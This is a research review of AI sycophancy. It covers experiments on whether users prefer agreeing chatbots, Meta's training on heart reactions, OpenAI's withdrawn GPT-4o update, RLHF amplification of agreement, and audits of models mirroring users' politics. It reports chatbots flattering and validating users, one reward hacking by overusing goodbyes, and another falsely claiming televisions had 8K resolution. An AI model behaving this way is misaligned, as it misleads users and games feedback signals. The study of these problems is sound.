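Trust is probably not the whole explanation. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed with users. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in their attitudes. People might therefore enjoy a chatbot that was warm towards them and gave them facts from both sides, but the experiment didn't test one.

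The critical chatbots might also have been less pleasant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots that stayed civil throughout. Each represented either the participant's own political group or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. People were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own group agreed with them. They were less satisfied when one from their own group disagreed, even though it was civil, and less satisfied with chatbots from the opposing group, whether or not those agreed with them.

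### Adding a neutral option

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to each describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then have a three-turn conversation with each of three chatbots, labelled only Models A, B and C. One agreed with the participant, one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the participant's reasoning and offered counterarguments. All three used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format.

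When the researchers asked which of the three chatbots they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing one, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Neither the neutral nor the challenging chatbot was chosen by more than about a quarter of participants. Vote splitting between those two can't explain the result, because their combined share was only 45.4%.

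People who chose the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so a minority do seem to look for objectivity.

This experiment can't fully separate feeling understood from being agreed with. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even when it isn't told to, the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. That step could also have removed signs of sympathy. A chatbot that said "that sounds exhausting" and then explained the other person's side of the argument might have appealed to more people.

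### More agreement than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money in a share fund or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, and some after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

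The ordinary chatbot already favoured the participant's side. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the view the participant leaned towards, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. For 1% of participants, one of these answers decided which chatbot they got later, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

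The table shows how participants responded to the extra sycophancy and, for comparison, to a newer model.

| Measure | More sycophantic instructions | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The fall of 1.5 points is tiny compared with the average of 65% who wanted the same chatbot again, and it is statistically weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The extra agreement didn't make people more likely to want the chatbot again, but this result doesn't establish that they disliked it. The experiment also had no chatbot that was less agreeable than usual, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a balanced one.

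In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, and one had instructions to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful.

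The objective version scored lower than the ordinary one on respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52), all on five-point scales. Neither of the two sycophantic versions scored significantly differently from the ordinary one. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

The next table shows how the versions behaved in automated tests, and how often participants became less confident in their opinion after a discussion.

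| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after repeated pushback | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 9.7% |

Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between the first version's accuracy and its ratings the accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy tests used different questions from the participants' discussions, which covered three topics with no agreed right answer, so participants did not knowingly choose inaccurate answers. The objective version was supposed to judge claims on their merits, which can mean firmly taking one side, so it was not necessarily balanced. Its ratings fell furthest behind on respect, so its manner may have mattered as much as its disagreement.

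People exchanged about as many messages per discussion with the objective version (3.6) as with the ordinary one (3.4). A company that measured only engagement, by counting messages, would not have noticed that users were less satisfied with one of them.

### Why more agreement doesn't always help

These results are consistent with each other if people like agreement up to a point and ordinary chatbots have already reached it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, writing that current models may be close to users' "bliss point". Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Their experiments therefore compared a roughly ordinary chatbot with one that condemned people's actions, and people preferred the ordinary one. People also preferred Naveed and Fain's ordinary chatbot to their objective one. Ratings did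 not improve in either of the two experiments that made an ordinary chatbot agree more.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but the models have not become more sycophantic since 2024. We would expect this stability if companies had settled on the amount of agreement users like, and complaints about an over-agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 also suggest that users like agreement only up to a point. But companies have other reasons to restrain sycophancy, such as avoiding bad publicity, so a stable level doesn't prove that users are satisfied with it.

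A different explanation is that instructions to be more sycophantic add some things people like and others they don't. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. They found three components of sycophancy. Enthusiasm was associated with favourable impressions, the combination of flattery and eagerness to please was associated with unfavourable ones, and the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. If extra sycophancy raises all three, its effects on ratings could cancel out. However, the participants were reading someone else's conversation, and people may enjoy flattery more when it is about them.

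The subject of the conversation could also matter. People describing a difficult relationship may mostly want to feel understood, while people who earn a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly have a reason to welcome correction. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on tasks with a right answer than on moral ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain's participants discussed opinions, with no bonus for accuracy, and they didn't reward extra agreement either.

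Having no personal stake may also explain why Americans in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study preferred neutral political answers. To compare these explanations properly, researchers would need to offer the same people critical, balanced and flattering chatbots on both personal and impersonal subjects.

### Three weeks of agreement

People who prefer an agreeing chatbot after a short chat might like it less as its agreement becomes predictable. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 Americans to the agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

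Throughout the three weeks, people with the agreeing chatbot found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards, and were more inclined to act on their chatbot's advice than people with the neutral one. They increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

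They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. If so, users' ratings of the chatbot would not reflect this effect, because they had no reason to connect it with their disappointment in a friend.

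The experiment doesn't show what people would do if they were free to leave, because participants couldn't switch chatbots and earned a bonus for completing every session. Real conversations can also be much longer. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Dana Calacci says sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. Users who are content with the agreement they get in the first few minutes may eventually get more than they would have chosen.

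### What agreement does to decisions and attitudes

Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel with either an agreeing or a critical chatbot. Those who used the agreeing one rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

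This could mean that agreement hardened people's attitudes or that criticism softened them. Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility in an additional experiment that compared agreement with neutrality in 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeing chatbot had not made people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one had. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but agreement looks less harmful when compared with neutrality than with criticism.

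Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in the same study.

In their own experiment, ordinary AI advice moved people closer to agreement. Among participants who decided alone, those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

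Conlon and Schwardmann model how advice that is shifted towards each user's view can still bring users' views closer together. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One is inclined to invest $80 and the other $20, while the chatbot's information supports investing $50. The chatbot shifts its advice by $10 towards each user, so it recommends $60 to the first and $40 to the second. If both expect this shift and correct for it, they work out that the information supports $50. If each then settles halfway between $50 and their original view, they invest $65 and $35, and the gap between them falls from $60 to $30.

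Now suppose a more sycophantic chatbot shifts its advice by $40, so that they hear $90 and $10. If they still correct for only $10, they conclude that the information supports $80 and $20, which is what they already thought, and the gap doesn't change. The model therefore predicts that agreement does the most harm when users underestimate it. In the experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which is what we would expect if they had learned to discount its flattery. But frequent users differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

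Most of the 30 tasks were impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may do more harm in politics or personal conflict. Naveed and Fain's political discussions showed little sign of this. Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. However, the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave them less confident. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the same four versions, and their final drafts were of similar quality across versions.

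### What users wanted beforehand and thought later

No experiment appears to have asked people whether they wanted agreement or balance, let them choose a chatbot, and then asked weeks later whether they were happy with their choice. Surveys are a partial substitute. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But wanting the truth isn't quite the same as wanting balance, and people who consider an agreeing chatbot unbiased may believe they are getting both.

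Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to rate the kinds of support they would want in a personal situation, either from an AI model or from someone close to them. People rated emotional support and validation as much less important from AI than from someone close, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations. They valued practical advice and new perspectives equally from both. Another 391 people talked to either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeing one felt they had received more emotional support and validation, but no better advice.

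The agreeing chatbot's advantage was in the kinds of support that people had said they wanted more from friends and family, yet most participants in the three-way choice preferred it. That resembles the gap between stated and revealed preferences for news, but each study had different participants, and the survey didn't ask anyone to choose between agreement and balance. Some people may not realize that they value feeling understood until a chatbot makes them feel that way, in which case their later choice could be better informed.

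A follow-up after several months would help settle this, because someone who ended a friendship after a chatbot encouraged it would by then have seen some of the consequences. Researchers could also tell people how each chatbot was instructed and let them choose again. Cheng and colleagues think preferences might change once users can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

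## What happens when a model is trained on users' clicks and reactions?

Users give a model trained this way more positive reactions, but its answers can get worse in ways the reactions don't show. Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart emojis, and it earned some by saying goodbye too often. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

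Companies have a reasonable argument for training models on users' clicks and reactions. Paid raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and may not want what ordinary users want. A company with millions of users can learn from those users directly.

### What a reaction records

Users normally see one answer and don't rate it, whereas paid raters judge every pair of answers they are given. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a heart, which users can add by holding a finger on the message.

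The few users who react aren't a random sample. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Suppose 90 of 100 readers prefer a balanced answer about a new tax but never press the heart, while the other 10 prefer an answer that takes their side and press it whenever they get one. Every heart will go to a one-sided answer, even though most readers prefer a balanced one.

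A heart is also binary. Users who disliked an answer, quite liked it, or loved it but put the phone away are all recorded the same way, as not giving a heart. Users usually react straight away, before they can find out whether the advice was any good, so a heart is closer to a momentary preference than a reflective one.

When a user reacts to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison, the reaction may reflect the earlier conversation more than the answer itself. If a user presses the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, the last message gets the credit, even if the user would have pressed it after any polite reply. Comparing two answers to the same message avoids this problem, because the earlier conversation is the same for both.

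Han and colleagues tested how much is lost when feedback covers a single answer instead of comparing two. They took a public dataset of paid comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted raters' choices only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But a rater had judged every answer in this dataset, so the test did not cover what happens when users choose whether to react and some don't.

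### Meta's experiment with hearts

For the main study, the researchers trained a reward model on a million messages from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones would get a heart reaction. They added extra examples with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. Given one new message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

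The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three learned from two reward models based on paid raters' comparisons, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3.

Finally, they ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives different users different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million messages. The table combines the A/B results with scores from automated tests.

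| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds few of them. In a million messages, the first version would get about 1,000 hearts and the other two about 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user may have sent many of them.

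Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The differences in score are more informative: if the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, raters would prefer the first version's answer about 52% of the time after a fall of 0.07, and about 56% of the time after a fall of 0.25. The safety results also got slightly worse, but the decline was no larger at the higher weight, so some of it could be chance.

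The versions trained on hearts changed most visibly in tone. They wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, though their answers stayed about the same length. When a user expressed gratitude, for example, the first version replied "No worries, take care!", while an answer with a high heart score wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

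After training, the chatbot also said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because people often send one when a good conversation is over. The version with the highest weight overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and in one conversation answered several gibberish messages in a row by saying goodbye. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure.

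The researchers did not measure agreement or balance, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model on hearts makes it agree with people. A bubbly answer about the tax can still give both sides.

### Hearts and return visits

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. For each new user, they compared the share of messages that received a heart on the first day with whether the person was still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, which is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 52% chance. For a similar difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7% lower.

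This correlation doesn't show that people return because of the answers they gave hearts to. Someone who arrives excited about AI may give hearts and also come back, whatever the chatbot writes. The researchers adjusted for how many messages people sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but these are imperfect measures of enthusiasm. A better test would have been whether users in the A/B test returned more often when given a version trained on hearts, but the study reports only the hearts they gave.

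Even if those users had returned more often, they wouldn't necessarily have been better off, because people can enjoy talking to a cheerful chatbot that gives worse advice.

### Other uses of user signals

Another team at Meta relied on reactions much less when training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They tried five signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. They took their main reward from trained annotators instead, and used only two of the signals, replies and thumbs-ups, to help select training examples.

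Meta was still training for engagement when it used paid annotators, because it asked them which answers were more engaging. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of engagement depth. Over the project, the characters also went from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, so engagement and quality can improve together. The qualities a company asks people to reward may therefore matter as much as whether it pays them.

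Users can also give a thumbs-up to conversations with more serious risks than a premature goodbye. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could have disempowered them, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. But they rated whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a safer reply, so they may not have given the thumbs-up because of the risky parts.

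### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

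The update combined several changes, including to memory and the recency of the training data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

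Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. When the update reached everyone, vocal users immediately complained. One mockingly asked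 whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Return visits and users' ratings both favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew. The result for visits casts doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that returning to an app shows what people value on reflection. Many people may really have preferred that version, or the test may have been too short for them to notice the flattery or tire of it.

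When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Such complaints can't establish what users in general prefer, because people who complain online select themselves, just as people who press thumbs-up do.

The new thumbs reward doesn't fully explain the sycophancy either. OpenAI had gone back to a version from March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes regularly using signals such as thumbs to teach its models, so they may also have influenced the March version, though how much is unclear.

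In that first account, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, pay more attention to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try models early. It also committed to holding back a model with behavioural problems even if the A/B tests looked good.

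OpenAI still wants to use feedback from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They add that OpenAI's earlier shift towards these signals had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had since dealt with its worst effects.

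### How training magnifies a small preference

Even a slight preference for agreement in the data can produce a model that almost always agrees. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over a balanced one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

For the reinforcement learning step, write p for the chance that the chatbot gives the agreeing answer, p₀ for that chance before training and β for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If these are the only two possible answers, the best p is the one that maximises

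0.20 × p − β × [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

The part in square brackets measures drift, and is zero when p equals p₀. At the best p, a tiny further increase would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × exp(0.20 / β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the general rule for any number of answers, in which each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β).

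If β is 0.05 and the two answers start out equally likely, the odds of agreement become about 55 to 1, so the model agrees about 98% of the time. The table shows the results for other penalties and for a model that starts out agreeing only 10% of the time.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% |
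| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

If the penalty weight β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, its answers match the raters' split. With weaker penalties, it gives nearly everyone the kind of answer the majority chose, so the 45% who preferred balance would get it about one time in 50. This happens even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

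The same arithmetic can favour balance. If 55% of raters had preferred the balanced answer, the model with a β of 0.05 and an even start would agree only about 2% of the time. A much smaller majority can also have a large effect. If the 52% preference for agreement in the Community Alignment dataset were the split between two otherwise equal answers, training would raise the same model's agreement from 50% to 83%.

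Mixing rewards can produce equally abrupt changes, which may help explain how OpenAI's adjustments made its model more agreeable. Suppose a main reward favours the balanced answer by 0.20 and a reward for thumbs-ups favours the agreeing one by 0.30. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined reward favours balance by 0.05, and a model that has a β of 0.05 and starts out equally likely to give either answer agrees 27% of the time. With equal weights, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.05, and the model agrees 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give its weights.

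Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Developers have neither, so real training won't follow the formula exactly. Answers also differ in more than whether they agree with the user, so a clear, balanced answer can outscore a rambling one that takes the user's side. A β of 0.05 also has no fixed meaning, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

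The basic prediction does hold up in an experiment, though. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and usually scored the corrections higher on the rest.

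The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers, which optimises harder for the reward, made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The questions had right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often reward models prefer agreement to balance on a disputed issue like the tax.

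Shapira and colleagues also suspect that preference data will favour agreement more when people rate answers to their own messages. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, users' reactions are a riskier source of training data than independent ratings, because a person who presses thumbs-up is almost always judging a reply to their own message.

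### Do AI models mirror their users' politics?

Several AI models change their answers depending on the user's political views, though this varies by topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six models, using scripted users who differed only in their randomly assigned political views. Each user revealed those views in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

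On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, while the other models mostly declined to. Timoneda used two AI models to score the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table shows the four models whose positions changed most clearly with the user's. The last column gives each model's lowest and highest average scores across types of user.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Range of average positions |
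|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and gave strong conservatives a compromise. The ranges for the other three models are less certain because they are based on the minority of answers that took a position. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only about 3% of its answers to everyone else, and Google's Gemma 4 never took one.

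Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it sets out both sides. Gemma's first replies were counted this way, but they were long accounts of both sides, which is close to what many people mean by balanced information. A reader who wants the arguments and not a chatbot's opinion might consider them the best answers in the study.

Mirroring was much weaker on settled questions. Four of the models gave almost the same answer on climate change to people who strongly doubted the science as to people who strongly accepted it. Grok's answers varied most, averaging 6.78 with strong sceptics and 8.35 with those who strongly accepted the science, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. All six models condemned Nazism to every user, but all six shifted towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The models can evidently adapt to people, and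 something in how companies build them limits this on some subjects.

Users can also move a model's answers without stating their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, changing only politically loaded terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that favours the term used. The change of wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for the seven models with downloadable weights, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models.

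Some of this may be a reasonable response to different questions, since loaded terms can imply different facts. That is harder to argue where the study kept the question the same and added a short biography of the user. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, sex, age and education made little difference.

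### Why an audit can't identify the cause

Preference training could produce these results, but so could other stages of a model's development. In ordinary writing, a phrase like "illegal immigrants" tends to appear alongside particular opinions, and a model could pick up that association before anyone rated its answers. It could also learn from example conversations to match the user. Companies then add standing instructions and filters, which may affect some topics more than others.

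Audits test only the finished model, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process. For example, Grok 3 adapted its position on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The difference fits xAI's stated political aims, but it could also be a side effect of an unrelated change.

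Macmillan-Scott and colleagues write that researchers would need to compare the same model at successive stages of training to find the cause. Shapira and colleagues made one such comparison and found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This supports the idea that preference training plays a role, but their questions were factual, not political.

Separating the effect of users' reactions from that of paid ratings would take another test. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so testing all three with Timoneda's scripted conservatives and liberals would show whether training on hearts makes a model side with its users.

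## Can training capture what people want on reflection?

Training might capture what people want on reflection, but nobody appears to have shown this for balanced political information. Several methods get closer to people's considered judgments than an instant rating does, but researchers have tested them on shopping advice, grid-world games and articles about personal finance or celebrities. AI companies have written rules and tests about politics, but these set a standard of balance without finding out what each user would want.

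### Judging an answer after the outcome

If a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a television has the resolution she needs, she will be pleased with the answer until she plugs the television in. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends partly on the rater's guess about how things will turn out. The chatbot's answer influences that guess, so training on immediate ratings rewards answers that make people too optimistic. If people instead rate the advice once they know the outcome, raising false hopes won't improve the chatbot's ratings.

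Real outcomes take time to observe, and letting people suffer from bad advice is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. Their method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot gives advice, a user makes a decision, and a separate language model predicts what would happen next. The evaluator sees this outcome before comparing the chatbot's answers. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot told the user, so that misleading the user doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

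During training, a larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the simulator. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products but the user could not. Users scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed. Otherwise, their score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable one cost $600 would score 0.75. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the shopping score fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

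The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopping score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

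Someone who saw only the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. The hindsight version was also slightly less sycophantic in an automated test. It scored 0.667 (lower is better), compared with 0.700 for the other version and 0.685 for the model before training.

None of the training involved politics, where the method would be much harder to use. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to check. But if a reader votes for the tax after getting a one-sided answer about it, the simulator can't judge whether that turned out well without predicting the tax's effects and deciding which of them matter, which is what the two sides disagree about. Liang and colleagues point out that a simulator's errors don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead people. But a simulator biased towards the tax would still score answers higher if they led people to vote for it. It might be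 safer to show the reader the main arguments that an answer left out, and then ask whether she still rates it highly.

In the small study of repeated ratings mentioned earlier, Gebreegziabher and colleagues waited for real events instead of simulating them. Participants rated answers again after 44 hours on average. They lowered their trustworthiness ratings for 32 of the 71 answers and raised them for eight. One participant confidently told coworkers about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

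The browser extension tracked nine topics, none of them politics, and most of the conversations it captured were about homework. Of the five qualities tested, only trustworthiness showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and one such result in five tests could easily happen by chance. The repeated questions may also have influenced people. One participant said the questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her. She may have been reflecting, as the researchers hoped, or picking up on what interested them.

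A large AI company could easily afford to pay people to rate answers twice. Participants earned between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 for every answer they rated twice. At that rate, payments for 10,000 such answers would total at most about $113,000. Delay and dropout are likely to be more serious obstacles than cost, since people who come back to rate an answer again may differ from those who don't. Gebreegziabher and colleagues only collected ratings, so their study doesn't show whether a model trained on the later ones would be any better.

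### Reflecting before judging

People can also think harder before they give a judgment. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that shows someone a few examples of an AI's behaviour and asks her to judge each one and explain why. A language model then suggests which features she may be relying on and which she may have overlooked. She responds, and can start again if her view has changed. Next, the system asks her about the example for which its prediction of her judgment is least certain. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new examples, so it serves as a reward model for her alone.

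In the first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a character picking apples in a grid of orchards with different owners. The system's predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective conversation. Guessing would score 50%, because the measure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without it.

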